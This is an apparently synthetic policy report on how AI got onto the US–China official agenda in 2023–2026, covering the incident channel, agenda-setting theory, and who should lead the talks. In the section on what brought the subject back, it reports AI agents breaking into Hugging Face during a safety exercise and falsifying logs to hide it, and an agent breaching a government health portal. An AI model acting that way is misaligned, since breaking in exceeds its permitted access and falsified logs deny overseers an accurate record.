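# US–China talks on AI norms as an official agenda item, and what that changes for AI governance

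## The difference between an agenda item, an agreement and a norm

In September 2026 the United States and China announced a standing dialogue on artificial intelligence (AI) and agreed to set up a line on which each government can warn the other of serious AI incidents. The US government calls the talks the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue, after President Donald Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese government calls them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. This report calls the talks the "AI dialogue" and the warning line the "incident channel". AI is now on the official agenda, meaning the subjects that the two governments have agreed to discuss through their authorised representatives. This obliges officials to meet, prepare and take a position, but it places no new limits on AI companies or armies in either country, and any further effect depends on later steps.

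Press coverage of summits often confuses agenda items, agreements and norms. An agenda item is only a subject for discussion, such as "AI incidents". An agreement states what each side will do, such as "each government will report a serious incident within a day". A norm is a shared expectation about how states should behave, whether or not it is written into law. If officials in both capitals came to regard silence after a serious incident as misconduct, that would be a norm, even without a signed text. Governments can also sign an agreement without creating a norm, if they then ignore what they signed.

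### Who decides what two governments discuss

Leaders make the final decision about what to discuss, but they have little time, so ministers and staff do most of the choosing beforehand. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, told an American audience in November 2026 that he had helped to set up the AI dialogue at Trump's direction, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik. When Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they had about an hour to discuss trade, Iran, Taiwan, drugs and AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

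On the weekend before the September summit in Washington, Bessent met a Chinese team under Vice Premier He Lifeng. CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) described the talks as setting the stage for possible agreements. Berkowitz (2026) reported in Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Bessent concentrated on the incident channel in those meetings. Six days later, both governments included the channel in their published outcomes.

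China's commerce ministry described that weekend's talks as the first AI dialogue under the existing economic and trade consultations. Its spokesman said that the leaders' earlier consensus had guided the talks as a whole, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). So leaders give a general instruction, ministers turn it into proposals, leaders endorse the result, and officials are given the follow-up work. Anyone who wants a subject on a leaders' agenda has to reach the ministers' staff before the preparatory round, because most of the agenda already exists by the time of the summit. This is only one summit, and finance and commerce officials handled its AI preparation. Diplomats or soldiers might prepare another quite differently.

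Diplomats sort talks by who is in the room:

- Track 1 means talks between officials, such as the Bessent–He meetings.
- Track 1.5 mixes officials with outside experts. An example would be a workshop where Treasury staff and Chinese commerce officials sit with scientists from AI companies.
- Track 2 involves non-officials only, for instance a meeting of American and Chinese university researchers.

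Only Track 1 participants can put a subject on the official agenda, but people in the other two kinds of talks can give them drafts, definitions and warnings.

### What governments publish afterwards

A readout is one government's published account of a meeting, which the other side has not necessarily approved. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese state agency's account of the Shenzhen meeting, is typical. Most of its sentences report what Xi said, stressed or called for, but one says that "the two sides" agreed to map out an action plan for the relationship. A reader can look to sentences like that one for what the governments settled, and treat the rest as one leader's position.

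The White House prefers a fact sheet, a list of outcomes written for the public at home. The titles reflect that purpose. The White House called the one for the Beijing summit in May *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) and the one for September *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Fact sheets are also selective. The Federal's *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit highlights trade deals* pointed out that the May text left out Taiwan, although the subject had reportedly featured prominently in the private talks. A subject's absence from a fact sheet is therefore weak evidence that nobody raised it.

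A joint statement is a published text whose wording both governments have agreed on. The leaders of China, Russia and the United States released one in Shenzhen on 19 November. In it they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). That sentence is a reasonable example of a norm, since it sets an expectation about conduct but doesn't limit any weapon. On AI, the September summit produced two separate lists with closely matching sentences, which are stronger evidence of agreement than one readout but weaker evidence than a joint text.

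### What an agreement can contain

A safeguard is a specific limit or procedure that reduces a risk from AI, such as testing before release or human approval of a strike. On 20 November, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed on one, that no major military operation should start without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the Chinese account, Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The two statements have a similar purpose, but Xi's is an aim and Bessent's is a rule for armed forces, so an official in either country could comply with Xi's aim while breaking Bessent's rule.

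A confidence-building measure is a step, such as notification or a hotline, that lowers the risk of one side misreading the other without limiting either side's forces or technology. The incident channel would be one. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the dialogue itself could be another, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Such measures are easier to agree on than safeguards because neither side has to give up anything it wants to build.

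Verification is how one side checks that the other is keeping a commitment. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites. Similar verification for frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest general capability of their time, would let one government confirm that the other's companies had run the tests they promised. The AI sentences in the September lists do not provide for any such verification.

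### Six stages of agreement

The following scale is a sorting aid made for this reference. Neither government uses it.

1. **A leader or minister raises the subject.** In September the White House reported that Trump had advocated arms control talks with Russia and China, according to Yeni Şafak's *China, US agree on tariff cuts for $30B in goods*. The Chinese list, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has no such item.
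2. **Both governments record it in their published accounts.** Iran is an example, and a warning. The White House wrote that Iran can never have a nuclear weapon, while the Chinese list has Iran honouring its own commitment not to develop one. Both recorded the subject, in words that differ.
3. **A standing dialogue exists, with named leads and a date.** For AI, the Chinese list gives November 2026 for the next exchange and names nobody to lead it.
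4. **Both sides have a working procedure they can use.** A telephone line counts once each end has staff and a common list of reasons to call. The incident channel had not reached this point when the governments announced it: Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it.
5. **Both sides share a commitment to a safeguard, in words both have published.** The US and Chinese leaders' statement of November 2024 on human control over the use of nuclear weapons belongs here.
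6. **The other side can check the commitment.** The missile inspections under the 1987 treaty met this test.

Governments can reach the stages out of order. For example, the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons is a published commitment to a safeguard, but no working procedure exists to carry it out. A higher stage is not always more useful. A hotline that duty officers answer at night may prevent more harm than a published principle that nobody has turned into orders.

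A subject can also gain standing while losing substance. Arms control went from Trump's suggestion in September, which only the American side recorded, to a three-way declaration eight weeks later. But the three leaders agreed to dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, not to talks on limiting arsenals. Anyone placing an item on the scale should therefore note the exact commitment beside the number.

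### Why an agenda item can matter, and why it can be empty

The best argument for agenda items is that they make officials prepare. Once two governments have promised to meet in a given month, someone has to write the briefing papers, clear them with other departments and find out the government's position. The Board of Trade, a US–China body for managing trade in non-sensitive goods, went from a name in a summit document to a first meeting in six months. The leaders chartered it in May and put it into operation in September, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Officials held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and China's commerce ministry then said that a working group on agriculture would meet soon.

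Preparing for the meeting could matter more than the meeting itself. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, told VOA that for an incident channel to work, each government would first need a domestic system requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. If he is right, the agenda item puts pressure on both to write reporting rules at home before they have agreed anything with each other. Bessent has also said he expects the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. To do that, an American delegation would probably first have to decide which practices it considers best.

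Analysts made a similar point after the Washington summit. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, but the analysts it cited said the working groups were valuable because they could help keep disputes from escalating. One of them, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, saw the emphasis on working-level contact as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". He was describing an effort, and whether it succeeds won't be clear until a dispute tests it.

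The first reason for doubt is that both September lists set up the AI dialogue to "exchange views", which officials can do just by meeting and talking. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* described the promise of continued dialogue between the leaders as perhaps the summit's biggest deliverable. Trump told reporters the same weekend that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he was not looking to open up its technology to China. Those remarks leave room for warnings about accidents but very little for limits on development.

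The Board of Trade is also not a reliable guide to what will happen with AI. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told The Straits Times that agricultural trade was easier to advance than AI or chip export controls. Governments can measure tariff cuts and tonnes of coal, and both sides gain from them at once, whereas a full report of an AI accident gives a competitor information about the reporting side's weaknesses.

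An agenda item is useful if it requires an official in either government to do something next month that they would not otherwise have done, such as write a paper as the named lead. An item that is only a sentence in a fact sheet, with no official assigned to it, does not meet this test.

### Subjects that never reach the table

A published agenda does not show what its makers kept out. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) gave political science its standard vocabulary for this. Other scholars of local politics in American towns measured power by watching who won when a council or committee decided something. Bachrach and Baratz objected that this method misses how people with power can also restrict decisions to "safe" issues by shaping a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. They called this nondecision-making. It occurs when dominant values, accepted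 rules, power relations and instruments of force, alone or together, stop a grievance from becoming an issue that calls for a decision.

Their example is a small town that other researchers had studied under the name Springdale. Its school administrators had real grievances, but they knew that rural values prevailed, that the town traditionally decided everything unanimously, and that few professionals held leading posts. So they kept quiet, and their grievances never came to a vote.

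Bachrach and Baratz distinguished a nondecision from a decision not to act. Trump's refusal to slow American AI development is a decision, which he announced and critics can dispute. A nondecision would look more like Springdale. Suppose an official who favoured a joint limit on training frontier models left it out of a briefing paper because everyone in the building knew the president's view. There would be no record of a refusal. The experts who spoke to VOA did not expect the two governments to take up comprehensive AI governance, so one might look for a nondecision there.

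The same paper cautions against reading too much into success, using an example borrowed from the political scientist Carl Friedrich. A president sends Congress only the bills that a majority will like, and Congress passes them all, but this doesn't show that the president has any power over Congress. Similarly, if both sides agree on every item on a summit list, it may be because each proposed only what it expected the other to accept.

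In *Nondecisions and Power* (1975), Debnam criticized the theory for confusing issues that someone covertly suppresses with issues that a general climate keeps down, and for doing little to help empirical research. The objection has force for the AI talks because outsiders cannot read the preparatory papers, so they cannot tell a blocked proposal from one that nobody made. Bachrach and Baratz had partly anticipated it, conceding that a nondecision is invisible but arguing that an observer can see the latent issue and the bias working against it. An observer of the AI talks would therefore list what specialists and officials press for outside the talks, compare the list with the published texts, and look for a stated reason for each gap. If no reason turns up, a nondecision is possible but unproven.

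They also expected that when an issue kept off the agenda finally reached it, opponents would have to resist it openly. Something like that happened with arms control in November. The Global Times article that reported the three leaders' declaration also included the argument that trilateral negotiations were neither fair nor realistic at this stage, because China's arsenal is so much smaller than the other two countries'.

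## How AI got onto the US–China agenda, fell off it and returned

The United States and China have put AI on their official agenda twice. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping first added it in November 2023. Officials met once, in Geneva in May 2024, and then the talks stopped. The subject returned under Donald Trump, and in September 2026 the two governments announced the AI dialogue and the incident channel. They promised another session for November 2026, but there is no public record that it took place.

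In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the American political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why officials suddenly take up a subject that has been around for years. Drawing on interviews with health and transport specialists in and around the US federal government, he argued that three things have to come together. Officials must start to see a condition they used to live with as a problem they should do something about. Specialists must have a proposal ready, usually one they have been refining for some time. The political moment must also be favourable, for instance because a new president has arrived or the public mood has shifted. Kingdon called the short period when all this is possible a "policy window". He used the term "policy entrepreneurs" for the people who use that window to attach their proposal to a problem.

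Kingdon studied one government. In talks between two, the policy window has to be open in both capitals at once, which presumably makes it rarer and shorter. His account is also too easy to confirm in hindsight, because one can find a problem, a proposal and a good moment behind almost any success. A fair test also has to look for them in the periods when the subject lapsed.

### Woodside and the single session in Geneva

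Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Relations had been bad: China had cut off several military contacts in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and an American fighter had shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. Both leaders wanted to show that they had steadied the relationship. AI was in the news, a year after the release of ChatGPT, and two weeks before the meeting both governments had signed a declaration on the risks of frontier models at a British summit at Bletchley Park.

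After Biden and Xi's summit in November 2023, the White House wrote that the two leaders had affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI through government talks. The Chinese government listed an intergovernmental dialogue on AI among the summit's results. Neither government gave a date, and officials took six months to arrange the meeting. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, agreed in January 2024 to aim for the spring, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken confirmed the plan in Beijing in April.

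The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American side. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. The Americans explained their approach to AI safety and complained about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese delegation asked for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. Its main complaint was about American restrictions on Chinese technology, but American officials had already told reporters that those restrictions were not up for negotiation.

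Each government published its own account afterwards. They issued no joint statement, set no date for a second session and assigned no work to complete before it.

Neither government publicly explained why no second session followed. The dispute over chips may well have contributed, but it cannot be the whole reason, because Xi agreed to the talks at Woodside four weeks after Washington tightened its chip export controls in October 2023. The leaders also remained interested. Sullivan and Wang still spoke of a second round in August 2024, and in November Biden and Xi issued their statement on human control of nuclear weapons. The Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* mentioned that precedent in 2026.

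A more likely explanation is that the Geneva session ended without a date for another meeting or a promised paper, so no official had to do anything in June or July. By then the US election campaign was occupying the White House, and Biden's national security staff left with him in January 2025. This is an inference from the sequence of events, and a document from either government could disprove it.

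### The gap in 2025 and the truce in Busan

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office. By April 2025 the US and China had raised tariffs on each other's goods above 100%, and in July his administration published an AI Action Plan that treated AI mainly as a race to win. Officials in Washington still believed that AI was dangerous, but they were no longer trying to work with China on the risks.

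Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025 and agreed to pause the trade war. *Mỹ và Trung Quốc lần đầu họp nhóm công tác*, published in the Vietnamese state news agency's Tin Tức, called the pause fragile. In the Chinese account, Xi named AI among the fields for possible cooperation, along with telecoms fraud, money laundering and infectious disease. The White House's list of results covered rare earths, fentanyl, soybeans and tariffs, but had no item on AI. AI was therefore back at the first stage of the six-stage scale, because only one side had recorded it.

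The Busan truce mattered for AI talks indirectly, by giving both governments a reason to keep meeting. The leaders planned four meetings in 2026, in Beijing, Washington, Shenzhen and Miami.

### Beijing in May and Washington in September

The evidence on AI is weakest for the Beijing summit in May. In November, The Straits Times credited the Beijing and Washington summits together with new trade bodies, tariff cuts and better communication about AI risks, without saying which summit had produced which. A remark by the Chinese commerce ministry's spokesman is weak evidence that Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing. He told reporters on 24 September that the leaders' consensus had guided that month's trade and AI talks. The Beijing summit was the latest one completed by then, but Chinese officials use the phrase "leaders' consensus" about nearly everything.

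September is much better documented. On 17 September Bessent said he was willing to discuss "shared risks" from AI with the Chinese team that weekend. In *美财长贝森特：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能"共同风险"* (2026), a summary of an Axios interview, the Chinese news site Guancha contrasted this willingness with the administration's rejection of calls from people in the industry to slow AI development.

By 21 September, Bessent had told CNBC that both sides had agreed on a hotline or "incident line" for AI security incidents, and that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months, according to *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026), from the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix (凤凰卫视). The leaders endorsed the hotline later that week. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, CBS News reported, so the AI hotline was one of several measures for handling emergencies.

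Two days after the summit, a reporter asked Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun whether talks between the two countries would be enough to govern AI worldwide. Guo said China was willing to continue the talks and that the UN should remain the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In Geneva, China had taken the same position on the UN's role. This time Guo also tied the talks to the "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability" that Xi was promoting, which gave Chinese officials a reason to continue them that had little to do with AI.

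China's commerce ministry counts the September talks between the two governments as the first, while the American administration described the talks due in November as the first, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

### Shenzhen, and the approach to Miami

Before the Shenzhen meeting, Vice Premier He Lifeng spoke by video on 6 November with Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, about carrying out what the leaders had agreed. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026), records a Chinese protest about recent American trade restrictions but does not mention AI. On 10 November, Bessent told an audience in New York that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the AI dialogue but warned against illusions about the two countries' differences,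 according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

On 16 November, the American government restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres outside China. Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day. Also on 16 November, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries would affect the leaders' meeting. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, replied that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed and exclusive groups, according to the Chinese outlet Jiemian (界面) in *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理，不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026).

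Neither quarrel kept AI out of the meeting on 19 November. The Chinese readout called for managing AI risks together but did not mention the chip restrictions, The Straits Times noted. The American account came mostly from interviews. Bessent announced the understanding on human involvement in military decisions the following day, but neither government put it in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", Frudd (2026) reported in *Bessent* for The Epoch Times. But at the same APEC summit Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", so an official drafting a negotiating position could cite either remark.

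The leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December. In the summer, American negotiators were trying to narrow the G20's agenda to immigration, transnational crime, terrorism, foreign investment and "fair trade", according to two delegation members quoted in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) in the South China Morning Post. They spoke anonymously, before the September agreement. If AI comes up in Miami, it will probably be in the meeting between the two presidents rather than in the G20 sessions.

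### Whether the November session took place

Only one report, *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from the Taiwanese news site United Daily News (聯合新聞網), gives a date for the session. The site reported that the two sides had formally confirmed the next AI dialogue for "the 27th", evidently of November. It also described several rounds of contact, online and in person, about the agenda, participants and topics.

No public report that the session took place had come to light by early December. Both governments publicise this kind of meeting when it suits them. The agriculture group under the Board of Trade met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and China's commerce ministry published an account on the 25th, according to Tin Tức, so the silence about AI a few days later is noticeable. On 4 December He Lifeng, who leads the Chinese side, discussed the results of the trade consultations with Ian Bremmer, president of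 the consultancy Eurasia Group. The report in the Bulgarian daily 24 Chasa, *Хъ Лифън се срещна с президента на „Евразия Груп“ Иън Бремър*, does not mention an AI session. This is weak evidence that no session took place, since He Lifeng may have had no reason to bring it up.

There are several possible explanations:

- **The officials met and kept it quiet.** An honest exchange about AI accidents would be easier without a press release.
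- **They count Shenzhen as the session.** Analysts had told VOA to expect the talks "around or during" the APEC summit, and in September Bessent had named Shenzhen as the place. But the report of a date on the 27th, if correct, means that officials still planned something after the summit.
- **They postponed it, or the date was wrong.** The 27th was the day after Thanksgiving, an odd day for an American delegation to choose. United Daily News also gave the deadline from September as the fourth quarter, which would leave until 31 December.

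The difference matters because the previous dialogue, in Geneva, met only once. If nothing happened in November, the current AI dialogue has also met once by the Chinese count, and not at all by the American count. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the session's realistic goal was to start a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Others thought that exchanging information on recent incidents would be enough to show that both governments were serious.

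### What brought the subject back

The AI agent incidents of summer 2026 are the most natural candidate for Kingdon's recognised problem. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Paul Triolo told VOA that unauthorised access of this kind, in either country, would be a likely reason to use the incident channel. According to Yeni Şafak, Bessent listed uncontrollable agents among the threats future talks could cover, along with the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups.

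The incidents probably do more to explain the form of the September agreement than AI's return to the agenda. Xi had named AI as a field for cooperation in Busan, nine months before the break-in, and the leaders may have discussed it in Beijing in May. The September agreement added a channel for incidents, after the summer's events showed that such incidents could cross borders. Neither government has published anything naming the Hugging Face attack as the reason, so the link is inferred from the timing and from Bessent's choice of examples.

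The truce did more to make AI talks politically possible. It kept Bessent and He meeting regularly, so they could add AI to talks that already had staff and a schedule, which the 2024 talks could not do. The truce has also held up fairly well. On 24 November, despite the new chip restrictions, China extended its pause on curbs on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. The restrictions were serious because the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Chinese commerce ministry, said that Beijing was being patient because different American agencies had "different practices". Xi also wants calm relations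 before a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027.

But the truce alone cannot have been enough to bring about AI talks. It was in force for months before AI became one of its working subjects, and in late November the two countries were holding meetings on agriculture under it, with no AI session on record.

Trump has taken a personal interest in AI. Bessent attributed the dialogue to his direction, and Trump had the White House announce that he and Xi had agreed on the name "super intelligence". He has shown less interest in limits, as in his September remark about brakes. A leader's interest also does little to guarantee that talks continue. Biden and Xi discussed AI at Woodside and again a year later in Lima, but the officials' talks lapsed between those meetings. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that frequent summits become valuable when they build enough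 capacity "to reduce the need for presidential intervention in every dispute".

Bessent probably came closest to being Kingdon's policy entrepreneur in 2026. He pressed for the incident channel in September and attached it to the trade talks, which he ran. He Lifeng may have done as much on the Chinese side, where internal preparation is much harder to see.

### The part that unofficial talks played

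Scientists and former officials had been discussing most of these ideas for years. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing had run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. In October 2023 Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, and the Harvard scholar Graham Allison argued in *The Path to AI Arms Control* that Biden and Xi should discuss the dangers of AI directly, which the two presidents did a month later.

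The International Dialogues on AI Safety are the best-known example among AI researchers. They bring together senior scientists from China and Western countries, including Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, both Turing Award winners. The first meeting was in England in October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed "red lines" for AI systems, including that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In Venice that September, they asked governments to cooperate on incident reporting, model registration and contingency plans.

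Incident reporting is close to what the governments agreed to two years later, but the public record does not show that they got the idea from the scientists. Governments have used hotlines for emergencies since the Cold War, so an official could have thought of an AI version without reading anything from Venice. Evidence of influence would be an official who credits the scientists, a participant who took a draft into government, or distinctive wording that appears in both texts. No such evidence is public for the September agreement.

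Madhumita Murgia reported in the Financial Times in January 2024 that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva twice during 2023 for unofficial talks, and that officials in Washington and Beijing knew about the talks. This does not show whether either government used anything from them.

Officials also use these forums to send messages in the other direction. On 13 November 2026 Wang Yi met Americans who were in Beijing for a dialogue between the two countries' political parties, and urged closer dialogue on science, technology and AI, according to *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026) from VOV, Vietnam's state radio. A week before the presidents met, he was asking party, business and policy figures to support a subject already on the agenda.

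The unofficial talks may still have had influence that this evidence doesn't show, because they are usually confidential and an official who borrows an idea has little reason to say where it came from. Kingdon's interviews led him to think that specialists have more influence over which options get considered than over which subjects leaders take up. This fits the US–China case, where scientists may well have made an incident channel seem a normal thing to propose, but Bessent, He and their presidents decided to propose one in September.

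### The conditions when AI was on the agenda and when it was not

| Period | Recognised problem | Ready proposal | Political moment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | Both governments had just signed the Bletchley declaration | Hold government talks | Both wanted to repair relations | On the agenda |
| After Geneva, May–December 2024 | Still recognised | None with a task or a date | American election and change of president | No second session |
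| Early 2025 | Washington saw AI mainly as a race | None public | Tariff war | Off the agenda |
| Busan, October 2025 | Xi raised AI; the American list omitted it | None public | Truce begins | Recorded by one side |
| Washington, September 2026 | Agents acting beyond their instructions | Incident channel and a session in November | Truce and frequent summits | On the agenda |
| After Shenzhen, November 2026 | Still recognised | The same, with details unsettled | Truce holds despite chip restrictions | No session on record |

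Both times AI got onto the agenda, the leaders had a meeting coming up and wanted it to go well, relations were improving after a bad period, and the proposal required neither country to give up any technology. Chip restrictions were in force both times, so they do not by themselves keep AI off the agenda.

The danger from AI did not shrink in 2024, and both governments still acknowledged it when the talks lapsed. But they had no date for a second meeting and no work that someone had to finish before it. A new American administration and a tariff war then removed the people and the goodwill that might have revived the talks. In December 2026 the renewed goodwill remains and the same officials are in charge, but the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and neither government has announced a date for an AI session after November.

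## Choosing who leads the talks and what they cover

The Chinese list from the September summit does not name anyone to lead the AI dialogue. Before holding another session, officials have to decide which ministry runs it, which risks it covers and whether the Chinese side may raise American chip restrictions there. So far the two trade teams have handled the dialogue, more because they have access to their countries' leaders than because they know about AI.

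### Which ministry should lead

On Sunday 20 September 2026, Scott Bessent and Jamieson Greer met He Lifeng and Li Chenggang, China's trade negotiator, at JPMorgan's headquarters in New York. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, The Next Web). Bessent described this as a channel for communication, not a treaty. Staff from both teams continued the talks on Monday. The Chinese side had not yet said whether it accepted the idea, and the two sides agreed to meet again on AI but did not set a date, place or format.

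AI was a small part of the eighth round of US–China economic and trade consultations. In its comments on the round, China's commerce ministry mostly discussed tariff cuts, new councils on trade and investment, and the extension of an earlier trade arrangement, according to Global Times. The Chinese state account, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), mentions AI only in its headline and last sentence.

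The trade teams' big advantage is that they can get a decision. Bessent made his proposal on a Sunday, and both leaders had endorsed it by the end of the week. The trade consultations also settled who would speak for China. When a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry on 7 May who would lead its side of any AI talks, the ministry had no information, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* The Wall Street Journal had already named Bessent as the likely American lead. By September, He Lifeng was the obvious counterpart because he had been negotiating with Bessent all along.

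But trade officials are not specialists in AI, and disputes over tariffs and minerals can disrupt their talks. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China responded the next month with broad controls on rare earths, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Both governments later suspended these measures under the truce. If something similar happens after the truce expires in January, the officials responsible for AI will also be managing the retaliation.

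Bessent's other responsibilities make him an awkward partner for talks about safety. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI, according to *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office. In November his department helped write new chip restrictions. He therefore knows what Washington will accept, but Chinese officials may well wonder whether a frank report about an accident at a Chinese company would reach the people who draft those restrictions.

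Foreign ministries are the usual alternative, and Chinese diplomats led their side in Geneva in 2024. Diplomats know how to draft a text that both governments can publish, and they can keep talking when trade negotiations break down. But Trump gave the task to Treasury Secretary Bessent, so an American diplomat leading the talks would probably have to go through him for any important decision. The Chinese foreign ministry might also spend part of each session arguing for the United Nations as the main channel.

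Defence ministries have to be involved in setting any limits on how armed forces use AI, because they issue the orders. But they would be a poor choice to lead the whole dialogue, because they do not supervise AI companies and China has cut off military contacts over Taiwan, as it did in 2022.

Technical agencies are best placed to judge whether a report describes a dangerous model or an ordinary software fault. Paul Triolo told VOA that an incident channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, who could work through existing AI safety institutions or new regulators. But these agencies cannot commit their governments to anything politically difficult. Disagreements between departments also complicate matters on the American side. The Biden administration placed its AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department, and in November Bessent openly disagreed with Commerce Secretary Howard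 Lutnick over chip exports. Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research told CNA that China sees the infighting in Washington and that "they don't really know who they can talk to".

The best arrangement is probably a political lead with a technical group under it. Bessent and He would keep their access to the leaders and settle disagreements, while named specialists would meet on their own schedule, even when the trade teams cancel a round. The Board of Trade already works roughly this way, with a separate group for agriculture. An AI group set up only under the trade consultations could still collapse with them, so the leaders would do better to establish it explicitly in their own published outcomes. Their next opportunity is in Miami in mid-December.

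### Which risks to discuss

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations, a non-profit in New York, that he expected the two sides to use the AI dialogue to exchange good practice on evaluating and testing advanced models before release, and on keeping human judgement "firmly in command" of the technology. He also expected them to set up the direct line for serious incidents. The Straits Times reported that he said these steps were meant to guard against shared risks and prevent a misunderstanding between the two systems.

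These subjects need different people: engineers to compare tests, soldiers to help discuss human judgement in weapons, and duty officers to staff the incident line. A delegation of trade officials could start talks on all three but couldn't complete any of them, which is another reason to have specialist groups.

American priorities have also shifted during the year. At the Beijing summit in May, Bessent told CNBC that the delegations were discussing guardrails for AI and would set up a protocol to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). His statement is better evidence that AI came up in Beijing than the Chinese spokesman's later reference to the leaders' consensus. According to Stanciuc, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported before the New York session that the Americans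 intended to raise cyberattacks and the misuse of AI agents, and to ask companies in both countries to share information about threats. Testing before release and human judgement were prominent only in the November speech.

Outside experts disagree about how wide the agenda should be. The Center for American Progress (2026), a Washington think tank, wanted officials to concentrate on the risk of humans losing control of the most advanced models. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, the security studies centre at Tsinghua University, proposed organising the talks around three kinds of risk taken from the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review: misuse by non-state groups, malfunctions of advanced systems, and systemic risks to society. Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, suggested a wider agenda in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, which would also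 include AI's effects on employment and social structures.

A wide agenda lets each government raise something it cares about, but it also makes it easy to fill a day with prepared statements. Official sessions are rare, so it makes sense to reserve them for problems that one country can't handle without the other's help. If an AI agent breaks into computers abroad, for example, the government of the country it came from may be the only one able to find out what happened and stop it. Unemployment is also a serious subject, but each country can respond to it on its own, and economists can share findings at a university.

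### A shared vocabulary in place of red lines

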